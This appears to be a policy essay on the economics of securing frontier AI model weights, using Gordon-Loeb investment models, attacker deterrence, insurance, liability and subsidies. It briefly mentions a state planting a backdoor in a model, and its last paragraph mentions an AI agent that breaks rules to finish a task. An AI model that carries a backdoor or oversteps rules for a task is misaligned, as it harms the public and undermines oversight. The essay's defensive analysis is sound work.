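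External costs may be especially large in AI. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in a model for use in a future war. The backdoor would not reduce the developer's profits in peacetime, so the developer would have little financial reason to look for it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are delayed, widely spread or hard to trace to their source. Most of the harm a thief might do with a stolen model fits that description.

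### When the inputs are guesses

Nobody has measured any of the three inputs for a frontier model. Because of the square root, though, an error in the probability or the loss changes the answer by a smaller proportion. The developer's best spending is $12 million if the chance of theft is 0.5%, $61 million if it is 5%, and $214 million if it is 50%, so a hundredfold range of probabilities produces about a seventeenfold range of budgets.

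The price of protection has a different effect. The next table keeps the 5% chance and the two losses, and changes only the cost of halving the risk.

| Cost of halving the risk | Developer's best spending | Society's best spending |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $61 million | $214 million |
| $100 million | $124 million | $607 million |
| $1 billion | Nothing | $1.24 billion |

In the last row, the developer would spend nothing extra, because even the first dollar saves it only 50 cents of expected loss. Protection against criminals probably resembles the first row, since much of it is ordinary good practice. Protection against states is closer to the last row, because it requires new buildings and chips. A developer's security could therefore be sensible for its own purposes and still lack almost everything that would stop a state.

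The expected loss is hard to define if catastrophes dominate it. In many data sets, the chance that a loss exceeds x falls roughly as x^(−α). If α is below 1, the average never stabilizes, because sooner or later a new loss exceeds all the earlier ones combined. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) found values below 1 in records of cyber losses from 2008 to 2020, across most business sectors and types of risk. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) found a value between 1 and 2 in other data, which gives a finite average but an infinite variance, much like losses from natural catastrophes.

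Actual losses are finite, so a developer can always calculate an expected loss by assuming a worst case. But if the first study is right, the result will depend mostly on which worst case the developer chooses. *The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) recommends analysing specific scenarios rather than relying on past losses. For a frontier model, that could mean estimating the losses from several kinds of theft and sabotage separately, then checking how the budget changes when the worst one is included.

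The basic model also treats security as a single purchase. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), by Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, instead treats protection as something that becomes obsolete. If H is the level of protection, z the rate of spending and ρ the rate of obsolescence, then H changes at the rate z − ρH, so a company has to keep spending ρH to maintain the same level of protection. In their model, each attack also makes another more likely for a while, as happens when attackers learn of a new flaw. The best policy is then to raise spending as soon as attacks begin and lower it when they subside. A developer could prepare for this by reserving part of its budget for surges.

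### Attackers who try again

In the original model, the chance of an attack does not depend on how valuable the target is to the attacker. Ebel and Mitra added an attacker who also weighs costs and benefits. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability s, and a success is worth G. If the attacker makes y independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − s)^y

The attacker chooses the number of attempts that maximizes expected profit. When s is below 1 − e^(−c/G), even the first attempt costs more than its expected gain, so a rational attacker doesn't attack. Ebel and Mitra call the spending on protection that achieves this the price of deterrence.

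Their formulas greatly change the result of the worked example. Suppose the model is worth $10 billion to a foreign state and each attempt to steal it costs $10 million, RAND's upper figure for a routine state operation. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the state does best by making about 77 attempts, which give it a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. If the developer spends $61 million, the first answer, the chance per attempt falls to 0.7%, but the state can make more attempts and still have an 86% chance of success. To deter the state, the developer has to push the chance per attempt below 0.1%, which costs about $490 million, eight times the first answer.

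That calculation is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that the state can make hundreds of attempts on one model and that a failed attempt doesn't alert the defender. On the other hand, a state in a crisis might value the model at much more than $10 billion. The direction of the result is more reliable than its size, since protection that looks adequate against one attempt can be nearly worthless against repeated attempts.

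Ebel and Mitra found that the defender's best choice is always to pay the full price of deterrence, spend some smaller amount, or spend nothing extra. A small change in the starting vulnerability can change which of these is best. They also found that a rational defender might spend almost as much as the entire potential loss, far above 37% of the expected loss.

*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026) models a defender who can pay to find weaknesses before an attack and to repair the damage after one. Depending on the costs, the best plan is to fund both, one or neither. In the paper's simulations, faster repair shortened break-ins but didn't make them less likely. Faster repair helps against someone who has taken over a job scheduler, but it prevents theft only if a limit on outgoing data slows the copying.

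Majumdar and Chavan also calculated how much testing is enough. If a system has N weaknesses and each round of tests has at least a chance ε of finding any given one, then the number of rounds needed to remove them all with probability 1 − δ is at most about

ln(N/δ) / ε

If a system has 10,000 weaknesses and each round of testing has a 1% chance of finding any given one, a 95% chance of finding them all takes about 1,220 rounds. Better tests with a 5% chance would need only 245. Both figures assume that every repair works, that later updates never undo it, and that the system stops changing. If new features keep adding weaknesses, testers eventually find each one, but there may never be a day when none is left, so the developer has to keep paying for testing.

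### Defences that work only when complete

The 37% rule can fail even without a clever attacker. Hausken published the first counterexamples, using defences that achieve little until spending passes a threshold. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, then broke the rule while keeping all of the original assumptions. Willemson started from a threat that a company can remove completely for a price b:

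S(z) = v × (1 − z/b)^k, for z up to b

The optimal amount to spend can approach 50% of the expected loss as k falls towards 2. If one technical condition is relaxed so that k can fall towards 1, the share approaches 100%. When k is close to 1, each dollar reduces the threat almost as much as the one before, so there is little reason to stop spending until the threat is gone.

Many defences against states are of the kind that Hausken described, which do little until they are complete. A shielded room with a gap in one wall still leaks signals, and a tamper-resistant chip is of little use if its manufacturer will sign malicious firmware. Suppose the expected loss from a breach is $500 million, and a measure would prevent the breach entirely if finished but do nothing if half-finished. The measure is worth buying in full if it costs $400 million, which is 80% of the expected loss, but not worth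 starting if it costs $600 million. A developer that spreads the spending evenly over several years, and stops when money is short, may get nothing for it.

Weak points that several organisations share cause a similar problem. Suppose the developer in the example spends its $61 million and reduces its own chance of theft to 0.7%, but a cloud partner holds a second copy of the weights with the original 5% chance. The combined risk is 5.7%, and the developer could hardly reduce it by spending more on its own site. *Coordination in Network Security Games* (Lelarge, 2012) extends the Gordon–Loeb model to networks in which one member's spending also protects others. Each member then has a reason to wait for the rest to pay. Developers are in this position with Kubernetes, accelerator firmware and other components that they all use but none of them owns.

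### Which protections first?

Within a fixed budget, the next dollar should go wherever it reduces expected loss the most, which isn't always the weakest or most valuable system. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) illustrates this with an imaginary manufacturer that sorts its data by value and chance of breach. The manufacturer should spend $4 million to protect a $100 million data set with a 60% chance of breach, but only $3 million if the chance is 80%. The second amount is lower because the example assumes that badly protected data has cheap, effective fixes and that the first few million dollars remove nearly all of the risk.

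A frontier developer could apply the same method to its weights, algorithmic insights and control systems, but it would need to know how much each measure reduces the risk. The closest thing to a published ranking is *AI Security Priorities*, in which Gekker and colleagues asked experts to score possible projects for the whole field. The researchers began with five interviews, from 30 invitations, and drew up a list of 60 projects. Fourteen people from industry, government and civil society then added to the list at a workshop and rated each project's importance from 1 to 5. Seven others estimated the effort each would take. The researchers also searched for existing work on each project and calculated

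cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The two rankings turned out very different, as a selection from the 68 projects shows.

| Project | Importance | Cost-effectiveness |
|---|---|---|
| National strategy to deter theft and sabotage | 46.89 | 0.18 |
| Government intelligence for developers | 46.75 | 0.14 |
| Confidential computing | 42.73 | 0.02 |
| Public-private investment in security | 38.50 | 0.17 |
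| Protocols for auditing AI companies | 36.83 | 1.74 |
| Secure weight module | 35.54 | 0.03 |
| Specifications for top-level practice attacks | 18.00 | 1.27 |
| Public library of security guidance | 8.75 | 2.29 |

The library ranked first for cost-effectiveness because it is easy and few people are working on it, although the experts thought it much less important than confidential computing. A small charity might reasonably fund the library first, but a government that wants to stop a state from stealing a model needs the hard items that ranked near the top for importance. Auditing did well on both measures, so it is the strongest candidate for funding now.

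Small differences between the scores aren't reliable. Before averaging, the researchers converted ratings of 1 to 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, so a 5 counts ten times as much as a 4. If one of the 14 people changed a 4 to a 5, the average would rise by more than six points, enough to move fifth place above first. Effort here includes organisational difficulty as well as money, so the results can't be converted into dollars. The researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks and could not count secret work.

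Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells audits and practice attacks to AI developers, and two of them are founders who own shares in it. Auditing and practice attacks have the second and third highest cost-effectiveness scores. Another author co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. The paper discloses these interests, and RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. Outside experts produced the ratings, but Irregular's staff helped design the interviews and the workshop. Buyers with no commercial interest also need auditing, so the recommendation is plausible. It would be more convincing if a group with nothing to sell repeated the exercise.

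### The value of spending early

Developers have to order shielded buildings and more secure chips years ahead. Gekker and colleagues estimate that developers could reach SL3 in about a year and SL4 in two to three years with their own money. SL5 would take at least five years and need government support.

In *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, Grunewald and Brass Gershovich of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy point out that building in security from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and that some features cannot be added later at all. The timing matters because companies are building at an unprecedented rate, and a site designed without shielding this year may hold a far more valuable model in 2029.

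Suppose that shielding a site costs $50 million during construction and $300 million afterwards, including the income lost while the machines are off. Paying now is worthwhile if the chance of needing the shielding is more than one in six. If nobody can add it afterwards, the $50 million should be compared with the loss the shielding would prevent, and even a small chance of needing it may justify the cost. Early spending of this kind provides what Nevo calls optionality, the ability to raise security quickly if the need arises.

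The opposite risk is building for the wrong threat. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) extends the Gordon–Loeb model over several periods and finds that an expected technological shift can lower the amount worth spending today, since the new technology may make the old defences obsolete. For example, a developer that spent heavily on a chip with one fixed signature scheme could lose most of the benefit if someone broke the scheme. Waiting also lets a developer learn more about what attackers can do, which economists count as a reason to postpone irreversible purchases.

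Each argument is right about different protections. Walls, separate power supplies and a single guarded exit will probably still be useful in ten years, whatever software attackers use, while detection software may be out of date in one. It therefore makes sense to spend early on features that age slowly and are expensive to add later, to leave room for changes in the rest, and to keep keys and firmware replaceable. Nevo's pilot sites would also reveal design mistakes before anyone repeats them at full scale.

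None of these sums is large compared with what companies are spending on data centres. IAPS reports that American operators were planning to invest hundreds of billions of dollars a year, most of it for AI data centres. If we take that to mean $200 billion, which is a low reading, the $214 million in the worked example is about 0.1% of a year's investment, and the $1.24 billion for expensive protection is about 0.6%. A full-scale SL5 site of the kind Nevo proposes would equal a tenth of a year's investment if it cost $20 billion.

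### Who should pay?

This table uses the worked example to compare ways of closing the gap between the developer's $61 million and society's $214 million. Halving the risk costs the original $10 million, and the attacker does not adapt.

| Policy | Total protection | Developer pays | Public pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $61 million | $61 million | Nothing |
| Public pays half of each dollar | $90 million | $45 million | $45 million |
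| Liability raises the developer's loss to $30 billion | $112 million | $112 million | Nothing |
| Public pays 90% of each dollar | $214 million | $21 million | $192 million |
| Law requires the socially best level | $214 million | $214 million | Nothing |

Developers have the most direct reason to pay, and they control the systems. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a company that invests heavily in reducing risks may lose ground to competitors that move faster. A security requirement that applies to all developers removes much of that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same law. However, regulators would have to know roughly what level of protection is best for society, and developers know more about their own systems than regulators do.

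**Customers** pay for some security through higher prices. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a provider that sells AI access to companies with safety-related costs of their own. These companies will pay more for a safer model, which gives the provider a reason to invest in safety, and competition among the companies generally increases that investment. This incentive covers outages and leaked customer data. But customers lose nothing directly when a foreign state copies the weights, so they have no reason to pay extra to prevent it. They also can't easily tell a secure developer from one that only claims to be secure. IAPS argues that a technical standard for AI data centres would let companies prove their security to customers, investors and insurers.

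Besides sharing out losses, insurers could push a developer to improve its security by inspecting it, charging it more if its defences are weak, or refusing to cover it. But insurance also creates moral hazard, because a company takes less care once someone else bears the loss. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers' pressure tends to outweigh moral hazard for catastrophes that harm outsiders, where market penalties for carelessness are weakest and managers are most likely to be overconfident.

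Trout doesn't expect this to happen in frontier AI without a law. Trout proposes requiring the few major developers to insure against catastrophic risks, preferably through a specialised mutual insurer that they would own together. Each member would then have a financial reason to watch the others' security. A company could not meet the requirement through an insurer that it alone owns, because it would still bear the risk itself. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though that company did not fund the research.

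Theft by a state would be the hardest case to insure. An insurer may call it an act of war and refuse to pay, as Merck's insurers did after NotPetya. Insurers usually spread risk over thousands of customers, but only a handful of companies train frontier models. One flaw in a common component could hit all of them at once. If cyber losses have no stable average, a premium based on past claims would be close to a guess. Insurance therefore looks more useful for the inspections it brings than for covering the worst losses.

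**Liability** makes a developer pay for harm to others, so it weighs the costs and benefits of protection more as society would. The incentive is limited by what the company can pay. In the example, a developer that could lose at most $30 billion would spend $112 million on protection, even if the courts held it responsible for all $100 billion. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. Victims would also have to prove that a particular theft led to their harm, perhaps years later and in another country. Liability works better for accidents and outages, where the cause is usually easier to establish.

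Public money is the most disputed source of funding. Gekker and colleagues argue that each further layer of security costs a company much more, while everyone shares the benefit to national security. They suggest direct funding, tax incentives, protection from lawsuits for companies with verified good practice, and government contracts that require a verified security level. Contracts give the public a secure service for its money, but they don't cover models that a developer keeps for itself.

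### The case against subsidising rich companies

The argument about external costs supports spending more on protection, but it doesn't show that taxpayers should pay. Companies that plan to spend hundreds of billions on data centres can afford to guard them, and their shareholders will keep the profits from the models inside. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* finds that subsidies raise profits as well as investment.

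Much of the public money would also replace what developers already spend. In the worked example, when the public pays half the cost, taxpayers spend $45 million but total spending on protection rises by only $29 million, because the developer cuts its own contribution by $16 million. The extra protection is still worth having, since it lowers society's expected loss by about $200 million. A legal requirement would achieve the same protection without transferring taxpayers' money to the developer.

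Badly designed subsidies can even discourage companies from strengthening their security. Japan is introducing a public security rating for companies, which can declare the lowest rank themselves but need outside certification for the next. Kanai and Matsuura (2026), in *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI’s New Rating System*, simulated how companies would respond. Generous support for reaching the lowest rank could make the next one less attractive by comparison, so that companies stopped at the lowest. Although this result was simulated rather than observed, a subsidy for reaching SL3 could have the same effect on AI developers. Public help also encourages companies to expect a rescue later, which Trout lists among the reasons they take too little care.

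The case for public money is much stronger where no single company could do the work or keep the benefit for itself. The government already holds intelligence about foreign hackers. Research on tamper-resistant accelerators would help every developer, including those that didn't help pay for it, and IAPS recommends funding it through programmes like DARPA's. A government-owned secure site would at least leave the public with an asset. If the state pays for a company's own physical security and chips, it could ask for repayment or a share of the profits.

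### Making attackers pay

A state can also reduce how much protection developers need by making theft more expensive for the thief. In Ebel and Mitra's model, if the threat of punishment raised the expected cost of each attempt from $10 million to $100 million, the developer in the example could deter the attacker with about $40 million of protection instead of $490 million. That may be why the experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* gave a national deterrence strategy their highest score for importance.

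Gekker and colleagues recommend that the United States write a classified plan for responding to different kinds of attack, with sanctions among the options, and publish a shorter statement that leaves some uncertainty about the details. They report that no office is responsible for writing such a plan. The American government can usually identify who carried out a major cyberattack, but proving it in public is harder. Announcing that certain data centres are vital could also help an adversary choose targets.

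The threatened punishment has to be large to make up for thefts that nobody notices. If the government detected, attributed and punished one attempt in ten, each punishment would have to cost the attacker $900 million to add $90 million to the expected cost of an attempt. A state that believed a stolen model would decide a war might accept that loss. Threats also do little to deter an AI agent that breaks rules to finish a task, or a criminal whose government shelters them, so deterrence can replace only some of the spending on locks, audits and guards.
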